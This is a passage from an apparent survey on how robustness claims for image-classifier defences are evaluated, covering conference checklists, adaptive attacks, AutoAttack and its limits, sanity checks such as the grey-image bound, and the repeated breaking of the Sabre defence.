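ICML adapted the NeurIPS checklist for its 2020 conference, but its author instructions for 2026 contain no checklist. ICML encourages authors to submit code and tells them that reproducibility and easy access to code will count in the decision. On the review form's six-point scale, an "accept" calls for good to excellent reproducibility, and the examples of papers that deserve a "reject" include those with inadequate reproducibility or a weak evaluation. ICML's written criteria therefore penalise poor reproducibility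 more clearly than those of NeurIPS, without requiring authors to complete a checklist. A reviewer could also treat a weak attack as a "weak evaluation", but only if they recognise that the attack is weak.

The ICLR 2027 guidelines, which applied to papers submitted in September 2026, strongly encourage but do not require a one-paragraph reproducibility statement. The statement only has to direct readers to the relevant parts of the paper, appendix and code. ICLR also encourages authors to submit code and reviewers to look at it, but requires neither. It does require a statement on the use of AI tools.

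ICLR does have one advantage for testing robustness claims, because an outsider who breaks a defence can report it before the decision. Anyone with an account can comment publicly on a submission, under their own name, for two weeks after the reviews appear. This works best if the code is public, but ICLR also lets authors share it only with reviewers and area chairs. Two weeks is also a short time to design an attack on an unfamiliar defence.

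The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) has the most detailed questions on chance and tuning, in the checklist for its January 2026 conference. Authors must say whether the paper states the number of runs behind each result, measures of variation, and how they set the random seeds. They must also say whether they judged improvements with a suitable statistical test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results without assuming that they follow a bell curve.

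The list's tuning items cover the number and range of values tried for each hyperparameter, the criterion for choosing among them, and the final settings of every model in the experiments. This is nearly enough for a reader to judge whether a baseline was treated fairly. The list clearly covers the baselines' final settings, but it doesn't specify whether authors must report the search for each baseline separately. A group that tried 50 settings for its own method and one for the older method might not have to disclose that.

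For its February 2027 conference, AAAI requires authors to submit a checklist with the paper and shows it to reviewers. Reviewers judge reproducibility from the submitted materials, and their judgement contributes to the decision. AAAI tells them to disregard promises to release code after acceptance and to assume that anything missing will stay missing. This rule is sensible for robustness papers because reviewers can't attack a model that hasn't been released. One item on the 2026 checklist is more lenient and lets authors answer "yes" if they intend to publish their code later.

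### Security conferences

Security conferences rely less on questionnaires and more on artifacts, meaning the code, data, models and other materials behind a paper. USENIX requires every submission to its 2027 security symposium to include an Open Science appendix, where authors describe their artifacts and either give reviewers anonymous access or explain why they can't. Acceptance is conditional on authors releasing any artifact that can be public, and a committee checks that it is available. For 2026, USENIX would already reject even an accepted paper if its authors withheld artifacts without a satisfactory reason. The *Submission instructions* on secartifacts, a website that hosts artifact rules for security conferences, asked for a permanent archive such as Zenodo and ruled out GitHub links, since authors can change or delete what is there.

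Other security conferences differ in what they require and when. For ACM CCS 2026, SIGSAC's *Call for Papers* also required an Open Science appendix. NDSS's *Call for Artifacts* set the deadline in its 2026 summer round two weeks after authors learned whether their paper was accepted. At IEEE S&P's *48th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*, in May 2027, artifact evaluation is optional and also takes place after acceptance. A committee awards separate badges for artifacts that are available, that work, and that let it reproduce the paper's main results.

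On a robustness paper, the last of these badges is easily mistaken for evidence that the claimed robustness is real. To award it, the IEEE S&P committee repeats the experiments and checks that the results support the main claims within an allowed tolerance. If a paper reports 60% robust accuracy under a flawed attack, the committee will run the same attack and find about 60%, so the paper will earn the badge even though its claim is wrong. The released model is more useful here than the badge because another group can attack it properly.

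Of these organisers, only USENIX has a rule aimed directly at robustness claims. Its advice for machine-learning submissions states that all papers should provide a threat model. Authors should describe the attackers they envisage, the parts of the system exposed to attack, and how general and practical the threat is. The 2019 guidelines differ somewhat, because they accept an unrealistic attacker if the aim is to measure worst-case behaviour. A paper on small ℓ∞ changes to CIFAR-10 images could have a precise threat model and still struggle to show that the threat is practical.

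### The requirements side by side

In the table below, "required" means that authors must provide the item or justify leaving it out. "Encouraged" means that authors should provide the item or at least answer a question about it, but its absence alone does not normally lead to rejection. Nobody enforces the 2019 guidelines, so in that column "required" means only that their authors expect the item from papers to which it applies. The ICML and ICLR columns are based on those conferences' author instructions, and the AAAI column is based on the 2026 checklist. For USENIX, the threat-model entry comes from its advice on machine-learning papers and the rest from its general call for papers.

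| Item | 2019 robustness guidelines | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2027 | AAAI 2026 | USENIX Security 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | required | absent | absent | absent | absent | required |
| Adaptive attack | required | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent from general call |
| Sanity checks | required | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent from general call |
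| Code | required | encouraged | encouraged | encouraged | encouraged | required |
| Checkpoints | required | encouraged, as one option | absent | absent | absent | required |
| Training seeds or error bars | absent | encouraged | absent | absent | encouraged | absent from general call |
| Baseline tuning | absent | encouraged (settings and how chosen) | absent | absent | encouraged (settings and values tried) | absent from general call |

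The detailed checklists from NeurIPS and AAAI cover run-to-run variation but not attack strength. ICML and ICLR have no specific item on either. The 2019 robustness guidelines largely do the reverse of NeurIPS and AAAI, covering attack strength but omitting training seeds. They also omit the tuning of baselines.

Code is the only item that all six columns share. With it, other researchers can repeat the training with new seeds or design a better attack, but they have to do this work themselves, usually after publication.

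The two kinds of list can't stand in for each other, because repeated training does nothing about a weak attack. Suppose a group trains a model k times. For run j, let rⱼ be the true robust accuracy on the test images, mⱼ the measured one, and gⱼ the gap between them, which is never negative because the measured figure is an upper bound. The average measured figure is then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j \;=\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j \;+\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} g_j, \qquad g_j \ge 0$$

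More runs make the average less sensitive to chance, but they don't shrink the average gap between measured and true robust accuracy. For example, five runs might give measured accuracies of 59.6%, 60.3%, 60.1%, 59.8% and 60.2%. The mean is 60.0%, and its standard error of about 0.13 points looks very precise. If a better attack later reduces every run to around 45%, the first estimate was off by more than 100 standard errors.

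Researchers who tested their defense with a weak attack could still honestly answer "Yes" to every relevant question on the NeurIPS form, provided that their abstract matches their results and they describe the attack in full, report error bars over five seeds, list their hardware, and release their code. A reviewer who relied on the form would have no reason to suspect a problem. A stronger attack can bring each measured figure closer to the truth, but it cannot show whether a half-point lead over the baseline would survive a second training run.

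### One form for all fields, or a special one for robustness?

A general checklist is much easier to run. NeurIPS received 6,743 submissions in 2019, about 9% of them mainly on theory. Authors and reviewers in every field can learn one set of questions, and other conferences can adopt the same set. General questions also catch problems that robustness research shares with the rest of machine learning. Pineau et al. cite earlier studies in which new methods often did no better than old ones after a more thorough hyperparameter search. Rice et al. and Pang et al. found similar problems in adversarial training.

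A special form might also go out of date. Questions about ℓ∞ budgets and gradient masking suit image classifiers but make little sense for jailbreaks, and the best attacks change from year to year. A compulsory version of the 2019 list would also tempt busy reviewers to judge papers by ticking off items, despite the warnings that accompany the list.

The main argument for a separate robustness checklist is that general questions miss the most damaging mistake in this field. Health research already has specialized checklists. Pineau and colleagues note that the EQUATOR Network has registered more than 400 reporting checklists, many of them for particular study designs. A clinical trial and a laboratory test can go wrong in different ways, so their authors answer different questions. Robustness papers similarly differ from most machine-learning papers because their main result depends on how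 hard someone tried to make the model fail.

The case for a special set of questions is stronger, but these questions do not need a separate form. AAAI already divides its checklist into blocks and asks authors to complete the theory block, for instance, only if their paper makes theoretical contributions. NeurIPS has two questions that apply only to research with people, and other authors answer "N/A". It also tells reviewers to apply its criteria differently to five types of contribution, such as theory and negative results, though not to different fields. A conference could add the question "Does this paper claim robustness against an attacker?" and show further questions only to authors who answer "yes", so everyone else would have just one extra question to answer.

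The extra questions could cover only the threat model, the adaptive attack, the sanity checks, and the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each baseline. They would not become outdated quickly if they named no particular attack. The NeurIPS practice of accepting a justified "No" would suit them well, because the 2019 guidelines also let authors skip an item for a good reason.

For the adaptive attack, authors should have to describe which part of the defence they targeted, how they changed the attack to get around it, and what happened when they gave the attack more steps. A yes-or-no answer would not be enough, because by 2020 nearly everyone proposing a new defence had tried an adaptive attack and could tick the box.

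## When is an attack adapted well enough to support the claim?

An adaptive attack is designed around how the defence under test works, but it can still miss most of the adversarial examples. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen published defences and got around all of them, although almost all the original papers had included adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out what to change for the new one.

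The word "adaptive" in a paper therefore tells readers little by itself. To judge the attack, they need to know:

- the loss that the attack maximises, and why raising it brings the attacker closer to a wrong answer
- how the attack deals with each part of the defence, such as pre-processing, randomness or a detector
- the hyperparameters, including the number of steps, the step size and the number of random starts, with evidence that larger numbers of steps and starts no longer help
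- what the authors tried without success.

Papers that break defences often leave out the failed attempts. Tramèr and colleagues thought this was partly why so many authors adapted attacks badly, since they had seen only finished attacks and not how anyone had found them. Their paper describes the whole process of attacking each defence, including the failed attempts.

### The thirteen defences

All thirteen defences came from ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, so independent reviewers had judged them sound. Tramèr and colleagues wanted each defence to illustrate a different idea, so when they expected two to fail in the same way, they chose only one. They reported on every defence they selected, not only those they broke. But they did not select the defences at random, so we cannot infer from their breaking all thirteen how often published defences fail. All the defences' authors who replied agreed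 that the attacks worked.

The new attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Besides simplicity, Tramèr and colleagues drew out six themes:

- attack the whole defence, or something close to it
- find the parts of a complicated defence that matter and target those
- change the objective if another is easier to pursue, such as one particular wrong class
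- use a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success
- try different ways of optimising the loss, including gradient-free ones
- use a strong adaptive attack in adversarial training.

Poor hyperparameters were enough to explain one of the failures. The defence trains several networks together and encourages them to differ in how they rank the wrong classes. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48% at ε = 0.01, after PGD attacks with ten steps of ε/10. Ten such steps move a pixel value by at most ε, which is half the width of the allowed range, so an attack that starts at one edge can't reach the other. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, and more steps made no further difference. Three random starts brought it to 7%, and adding a very different attack brought it to 0%. The original evaluation included many attacks,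 but three of them were closely related to PGD and were likely to fail together.

Another defence failed because of how its code combined the parts. It uses several networks to answer different yes-or-no questions about an image, then chooses the class that best fits the answers. The code squeezed the networks' scores into the range from 0 to 1 and then took logarithms twice, which made the gradients numerically unstable. The defence's reported accuracy was 57% at ε = 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues removed these conversions, used a more stable loss, and reduced the accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts reduced it to below 5%.

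Failed attempts are worth reporting because they can help explain why an attack is weak. One defence trains a network to place each image near a fixed point for its class, then answers with the class of the nearest point. An existing attack reduced its accuracy to 24%. The network's top score was close to 0 and the others were around −200, so Tramèr and colleagues divided all the scores by a large constant, a trick that had broken an older defence. Accuracy fell only to 18%, but rescaling should not have helped at all, which suggested that the attack was using the wrong loss. When they used the distance to a wrong class's point as the loss instead, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

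### A well-tested defence in detail

Tramèr and colleagues at first expected asymmetrical adversarial training to survive. It uses a separate detector for each class, and detector i gives an image the score hᵢ. The model answers with the class whose detector gives the highest score and refuses to answer if even that score is below a threshold. The detectors were ordinary networks, and the defence's authors had designed an attack for the complete system. For an image with correct class y, it looked for the altered image x′ that maximises

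$$L(x', y) = \max_{i \neq y} h_i(x')$$

The robust accuracy under this attack was 55% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

This loss can rise without bringing the attacker any closer to success. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 4 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and less for everything else, and the threshold is 1. One permitted change raises both scores by 2, to 6 and 3. The loss rises from 1 to 3, but the model still classifies the picture as "cat". Another change gives "cat" 1.5 and "dog" 2. The loss rises only to 2, but the model now classifies the picture as "dog". An attack that maximises this loss selects the first change, and more steps would not help, because even a perfect optimiser would do the same.

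The replacement attack picks a wrong class t and maximises

$$h_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x')$$

until t leads by a small margin. It then maximises hₜ alone so that the model does not refuse to answer. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result for each image. With the threshold set so that the model refused 5% of unaltered images, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. Doubling the steps and using ten random starts lowered it by only one more point. Together with the simplicity of the defence, this persuaded them that 37% was close to the true figure.

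### Training against a weak attack

Plain PGD adversarial training does better than 37%, so the more elaborate method had produced a less robust model. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attacks used in training were the cause. Only the detectors for the wrong classes had been trained on altered images, so the detector for the correct class had not learned to stay confident under attack.

This problem matters more for robust training than any other on their list, because a weak attack used in training can damage the model as well as inflate its reported accuracy. For weights θ, let a(x) be the change that the training attack finds for image x. The loss that training reduces is then

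$$L(\theta, x + a(x), y) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - g(x), \qquad g(x) \ge 0$$

where g(x) is the amount by which the attack falls short of the worst permitted change. Training can reduce the left-hand side by making the worst case less harmful, which is real robustness. It can also do so by increasing g(x), which only makes the attack worse at finding adversarial examples. The FGSM-trained models that collapsed to 0% under PGD are an extreme case.

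A component that disrupts gradients makes this more likely. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network (the top tenth in the version tested) and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image alter which outputs are kept, so the gradient is valid only very close to the current point. A ResNet-18 that combined the component with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 50.0% under attack. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step of their attack, accuracy fell to 0.16%.

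ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its reported accuracy with adversarial training was about 50%. An attack that averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions lowered this to 32%, while the same ResNet-18 architecture keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone.

A paper on a new training method should describe the training attack as fully as the test attack, and the test attack should be stronger. The paper should also report results for a plain adversarially trained network of the same architecture, tested against equally strong attacks. Without that comparison, ME-Net's 32% accuracy under attack might look like a modest success, since an undefended network would score close to zero.

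### AutoAttack

Designing an attack for every new defence takes skill, and authors have little incentive to break their own work. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could evaluate their defences badly. They blamed the lack of a reliable test that needs no tuning, and built AutoAttack to fill the gap. It combines four attacks with fixed settings and keeps the worst result for each image:

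- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss. It starts with a step size of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls, then continues from the best point so far.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that turns the answer into each of nine wrong classes.
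- **Square Attack** is a random search that needs no gradients and sends the model up to 5,000 queries per image.

The second loss is there because the gradient of the cross-entropy can be so small on a very confident model that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, uses the model's raw scores z. With z₍₁₎ as the highest score and z₍₃₎ as the third highest, its basic form is

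$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Multiplying every score by 1,000 makes the model look far more confident but leaves this ratio unchanged.

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. Among the 49 without randomness, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in every case but one, and there it was only 0.03 points higher. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Some of the worst overestimates came from new forms of adversarial training, as these CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 show:

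| Training method | Reported | APGD-CE alone | Targeted APGD-DLR alone | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 36.5% |
| Bilateral, model 1 | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 26.9% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 36.6% |
| Bilateral, model 2 | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 29.4% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.2% | 56.6% | 35.9% | 34.2% |
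| Plain PGD adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.0% |

The original papers reported that the five newer models beat plain adversarial training by at least 10 points. Under AutoAttack, all five scored at least 7 points lower than plain adversarial training. An attack using only cross-entropy would not have revealed this, even with automatic step sizes. For adversarial interpolation, the untargeted DLR loss with five random starts reduced robust accuracy to 49.4%, and targeting one class at a time accounted for most of the remaining drop.

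AutoAttack did less well on a k-winners-take-all network (not the ResNet-18 that Tramèr and colleagues attacked), lowering robust accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.5%. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one and lowered it to 7.4%. In the standard run, Square Attack had already lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the gradient-based attacks, which is a sign of gradient masking. AutoAttack now warns users when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other three attacks. It also warns them about models with randomness, zero gradients or an optimisation loop at test time, the three types that RobustBench excludes.

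Authors who report an AutoAttack score should also say whether any warning appeared. But the 0.2-point warning works only if Square Attack succeeds. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes models that lost only a few points under 50-step PGD, although an attack with approximated gradients fooled them almost every time. Square Attack could work against a single such model, but it failed against simple ensembles that chose among these models at random. Those ensembles came close to the best AutoAttack scores then known.

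### Can AutoAttack replace an adaptive attack?

Many authors treat AutoAttack as if it could replace an adaptive attack. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that its results are "unlikely to be inflated by obfuscated gradients" because AutoAttack contains varied attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, use AutoAttack to answer the 2019 checklist, including its item on adaptive attacks. Their paper argues that certain privacy defences make models less robust, so overestimating those models' robustness would weaken its case, whereas an overestimate would strengthen the case of a paper that claims improved robustness.

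Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, called it "the minimal test for any new defense" and did not offer it as a substitute for adaptive attacks. Croce and colleagues wanted RobustBench to include adaptive evaluations alongside AutoAttack, partly to keep new defences from overfitting to it. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", though *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests how well language models can write them.

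There is a case for substituting AutoAttack for an adaptive attack, because an author who runs AutoAttack properly will often learn more than one who designs a poor adaptive attack. Croce and Hein tested four of the thirteen defences, and AutoAttack reduced accuracy far below the reported figure for all four, with only a general adjustment for randomness. For ME-Net with adversarial training, it reduced accuracy to 26.3%, compared with 32% under the hand-designed attack, although the test images and perhaps the checkpoints differed.

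AutoAttack only tries to change the predicted class, so it isn't designed to evade a detector. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked flags images whose scores shift unusually when it adds noise. Standard attacks are easy to catch this way because they produce images that are abnormally confident or very close to a class boundary. Tramèr and colleagues instead made images whose scores matched those of a genuine image from another class, and allowed for the detector's noise. These images fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of them.

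### When the standard suite is enough

AutoAttack is a reasonable way to meet the adaptive-attack item for a plain adversarially trained network, meaning one with ordinary layers and no test-time randomness, gradient-blocking pre-processing or detector. A gradient attack on such a network already targets the whole defence, so it needs little adaptation. Results on the PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues support this. Croce and colleagues noted in 2021 that the best two attacks on that group's public leaderboard for the model differed by only 0.03 points. *Less is more* removed parts of AutoAttack in tests on four robust models and found that shorter sequences of attacks often did as well.

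Authors who change only the training data or the learning-rate schedule could therefore run AutoAttack, report that it gave no warnings, and explain why the network needs no special attack. A new training loss needs more care because it can make the network produce unusual scores that mislead standard attacks. AutoAttack caught this in the five newer models in the table, but authors should still check whether more steps or another attack loss lowers the robust accuracy.

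Even for ordinary networks, AutoAttack does not find the lowest possible robust accuracy. In 2022, *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* reported lower robust accuracy on nearly 50 models with about a tenth of the iterations. "Adaptive" here means that the attack adjusts itself automatically, for example by choosing better starting points, not that a person studied the defence. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues built new ensembles from a large pool of attacks and tested them on 13 defences. Over a range of perturbation budgets, their ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 defences for ℓ2 changes and on up to 10 for ℓ∞ changes. The ℓ2 result took 4,000 passes through the model per image, compared with up to 7,566 for AutoAttack.

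Scionis and colleagues also object that AutoAttack doesn't show how far its figure is from the worst case. They measure the distance to the best result from their whole pool of attacks, which is useful but still depends on what the pool contains. A lead of a few tenths of a point under AutoAttack alone is weak evidence that one method is better, since a slightly stronger attack might reverse it.

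AutoAttack's default version is not enough to test randomised defences, because it decides whether an attack has succeeded from a single run of the model. The model may misclassify an altered image on one run and classify it correctly on the next, but AutoAttack has already counted the image as a success and stops improving it. Buntender's *AutoAttackFix*, which accompanies a 2025 ICLR paper on diffusion-based purification, changes how AutoAttack selects these images. Purification defences use a generative model to clean an image before classifying it, usually in many random steps. An attacker has to average over that randomness and get a usable gradient through the whole cleaning process, which can take a great deal of computation.

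An attack on a defence with non-differentiable parts, such as thermometer encoding, needs a replacement gradient, and the right replacement depends on the defence. AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even a fully differentiable defence if its components are combined in an unusual way, as in "ensemble everything everywhere".

AutoAttack also becomes less reliable if authors use it to develop the defence. Suppose they compare two versions of a training method. Version A has a true robust accuracy of 48%, which AutoAttack estimates as 50%. Version B's is 46%, but AutoAttack misses more adversarial examples and gives 52%. The authors will choose B, the less robust model, and the more versions they compare, the more likely they are to pick one that AutoAttack overestimates. They can reduce this risk by choosing the final version with AutoAttack and then testing it with a strong attack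 they did not use during development.

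## Which sanity checks expose a faulty evaluation?

Some results are impossible if the attack behind them works properly. For example, a model cannot become harder to fool when the attacker may change the image more. The 2019 robustness guidelines use several such relations as sanity checks. Reviewers can apply many of them to a paper's reported numbers without running code or knowing how to design an adaptive attack on the defence.

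### How results should relate to each other

Let R(ε) be a model's true robust accuracy at perturbation budget ε. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so for ε₁ ≤ ε₂

$$R(\varepsilon_2) \le R(\varepsilon_1) \le R(0)$$

R(0) is the clean accuracy. Accuracy under attack can't exceed it, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. Measured accuracy sometimes rises with ε anyway, because each run of an attack is a separate search and may miss an example that a run at a smaller ε found. That example is still allowed at the larger ε, so the evaluator could have reused it. If accuracy rises with ε, the attack is missing adversarial examples that are known to exist.

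Carlini and colleagues ask authors to plot accuracy against ε until the attack succeeds on every image. With PGD, this takes a separate run for each budget or a binary search for each image. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change takes less compute, because the evaluator can run it once and sort the images by distance. If the curve reaches zero, the attack can at least find adversarial examples when they are plentiful, though it may still miss most of them at 8/255.

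Iterative attacks should also beat single-step ones, since they can keep improving on their first step. The guidelines call them "strictly more powerful", though an individual PGD run may settle on a worse point than one large step would have reached. If the single-step attack does better over a whole test set, the iterative attack usually has a bug or a badly chosen step size. Plotting the loss at each step for a single image helps to find the cause. If the loss often moves in the wrong direction, a smaller step may help. Passing this check is weak evidence that the evaluation is sound, because both kinds of attack fail equally on a model with zero gradients.

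Doubling the number of attack iterations should change the result very little. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, while black-box attacks can need over 100,000 queries. They also cite a white-box attack that needed a million iterations. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applied a similar check to defences that clean up images of web-shop pages for AI agents. It extended the attack to 180 iterations on 20 pages and also ran a second attack. One defence's accuracy fell by 2.5 points and another's by 15, so the original attack on the latter had been too weak. But a stable result doesn't prove that an attack is strong, because an attack that gets stuck immediately will give the same accuracy after 10 steps as after 10,000.

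White-box attacks should do at least as well as gradient-free ones, because someone who has the weights can also run any attack that doesn't use them. When a gradient-free attack does better, Carlini and colleagues advise looking at the images on which only that attack succeeded and asking what they have in common. Passing this check means little if the gradient-free attack is weak. Randomised models defeated most such attacks in 2019. Attacks that rely on the model's confidence also fail if the defence rounds its scores. Hard-label attacks avoid this problem but need many more queries.

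Evaluators should make this comparison image by image. Suppose a gradient-based attack fools a model on 60 of 100 images and a gradient-free attack fools it on 40. The averages look fine. But if 25 of those 40 are images on which the gradient-based attack failed, the gradients are probably misleading it. The same data also give a lower robust accuracy. For a set of attacks A, where a(xᵢ) is now the altered image that attack a returns,

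$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_{a \in A}\mathbf{1}\left[f(a(x_i))=y_i\right] \;\le\; \min_{a \in A}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\left[f(a(x_i))=y_i\right]$$

In this example, accuracy is 40% under the best single attack, but it falls to 15% when an image counts as a failure if either attack fooled the model. Combining attacks this way never raises the measured accuracy, but it can't reveal adversarial examples that all the attacks missed.

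### The grey-image limit

At a large enough budget, one trivial attack works on every classifier. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and let g be the image in which every value is 0.5. For any image x,

$$\|x-g\|_\infty = \max_i |x_i - 0.5| \le 0.5$$

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can therefore replace every test image with g, a uniform grey square. A classifier without randomness gives g the same answer each time. If that answer is "7", the classifier is right only when the original image was a seven. A randomised classifier may vary its answers, but g contains no information about the original. If p_c is the share of test images in class c, and q_c is the probability that the classifier answers c when shown g, its expected accuracy is

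$$\sum_c p_c\, q_c \;\le\; \max_c p_c$$

With ten equally common classes, the limit is 10%. It is slightly higher on MNIST, where some digits are more common than others. If a paper reports accuracy above the limit at ε = 0.5, its evaluation must contain a mistake, whatever the model or training method.

The limit assumes that the model must classify every input. A defence that is allowed to reject suspicious inputs could learn to reject grey squares, but this would not help at ε = 1, because the attacker could replace the image with a genuine one from another class.

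Similar limits apply to other norms. Carlini and colleagues note that the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so claims of robustness beyond that distance are not credible.

For tasks other than classification, authors need to work out what accuracy guessing would give. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tested its attack at budgets up to 128/255, just over half the pixel range. At that budget, the accuracy of the two purifiers it checked fell to 30% and 35%. Whether that is low enough depends on how often an agent would choose correctly if it saw only a blank page.

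### Sabre, read against the list

In 2024, IEEE S&P, a top security conference, published a defence that failed several of these checks. The defence, *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024), filters an image and reconstructs it before classification. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) had the language model GPT-4 check the Sabre paper against the 2019 checklist.

The clearest problem was the accuracy at ε = 0.5. GPT-4 estimated it from a figure as about 92.66%. Carlini's blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, gives the claim as over 60% on MNIST. A graph can't be read to two decimal places, but even a rough reading was enough to show that the evaluation was wrong, because both estimates are far above the limit of about 10%.

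In one comparison, Sabre's accuracy was 83% without an attack and 94% under attack. Its authors replied that the defence removes noise from the inputs, which makes the model more accurate. Carlini answered that, if so, leaving the images unchanged would be a stronger attack than the ones they had used. Denoising might explain the higher figure, but 94% still can't be the robust accuracy, because an attacker can submit the original images.

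The paper also reported that PGD with 100 steps did less damage than a single-step attack, which suggests that the PGD attack was broken. In addition, a baseline was implemented incorrectly, which would undermine the comparison with earlier work even if Sabre's own figures had been right.

GPT-4's reading doesn't show how well a language model would screen ordinary submissions, because Sabre's faults were unusually obvious and Carlini, who chose the example, has broken more than 30 published defences.

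### One line of code, several times

The cause was a bug in how Sabre's evaluation code used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the substitute-gradient technique that Athalye and colleagues used against thermometer encoding. The code applied BPDA to Sabre's main image transformation, where it didn't belong, so the attack followed the wrong gradient. Carlini fixed the bug by editing one line, and robust accuracy fell to 0%.

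Diallo and Patras replied that their first code release had been incomplete and published a new version. This version rounded pixel values, a step that the paper had not described. At MNIST's usual budget of 0.3, the code rounded each value to 0 or 1. An attacker does need BPDA for a step like rounding, but this time the evaluation left it out. Carlini added BPDA, again by changing one line, and broke the modified defence.

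The authors said they had left the new component out of the paper for lack of space and because it wasn't fundamental to the method. Carlini objected that the paper should have described the component if the defence fails without it, and that the original defence is insecure if the component is unnecessary. This objection seems right to the extent that the published robustness figures depend on the component. Authors may fix bugs in released code, but they need to evaluate the defence again if they add a new protective step.

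The authors then said that the second version also needed a change to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times over six weeks but received neither the code nor a description of the change, and an appeal to the conference's programme chairs did not help. He published his criticism on 6 May 2024. Later that month, the authors sent him a third version with about 300 lines of changes, which the paper also did not document. He broke it by disabling one line and added this third break to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*.

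IEEE S&P does not appear to have published a correction. The paper remains in the proceedings, and in November 2025 its entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, showed no retraction or correction.

Carlini found similar errors in a paper from the previous year's conference. The paper reported an attack success rate of about 30% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2.5, although pixel values ran only from 0 to 1. At a budget of 1, an attacker can replace any image with any other. The paper also claimed robustness against an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of an image, which in MNIST usually contains the whole digit.

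Researchers who break defences make mistakes too. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) re-examined one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues had reported broken in 2018. They had accidentally weakened the defence when they re-implemented it, and their published attack did not work on the correct version. A corrected attack still reduced accuracy to 0.1%, so their conclusion was still correct, but it could have been wrong. Anyone who rebuilds a defence should first check that the copy behaves like the original.

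### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues monitor an attack while it runs, whereas the checks so far use its final results. They divide a gradient-based attack into steps: choose a starting point, replace the model with a simpler copy if necessary, follow the gradient, return to the permitted set, and output the best image found. Each of their six indicators detects a failure at one of these steps or in the gradients the attack follows.

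| Indicator | When it is triggered | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | Use BPDA for the step responsible |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes a lot between almost identical images | Average over the model's randomness or over noisy copies |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that fails | Return the best image found |
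| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving when the attack stopped | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools the simpler copy but not the real defence | Attack a copy that includes every part of the defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on ε | Change the loss |

For unstable predictions, the evaluator draws s random points very close to the image and compares their losses L₁, …, L_s with the loss L₀ at the image itself:

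$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

Pintor and colleagues use 100 points and trigger the indicator if V is at least 10%. For incomplete optimisation, they track the best loss reached and trigger the indicator if at least 1% of its total improvement came in the last ten steps. If the best loss falls from 5.0 to 1.0 over a run, and from 1.2 to 1.0 in the last ten steps, those steps account for 5% of the improvement, so the attack should have run longer.

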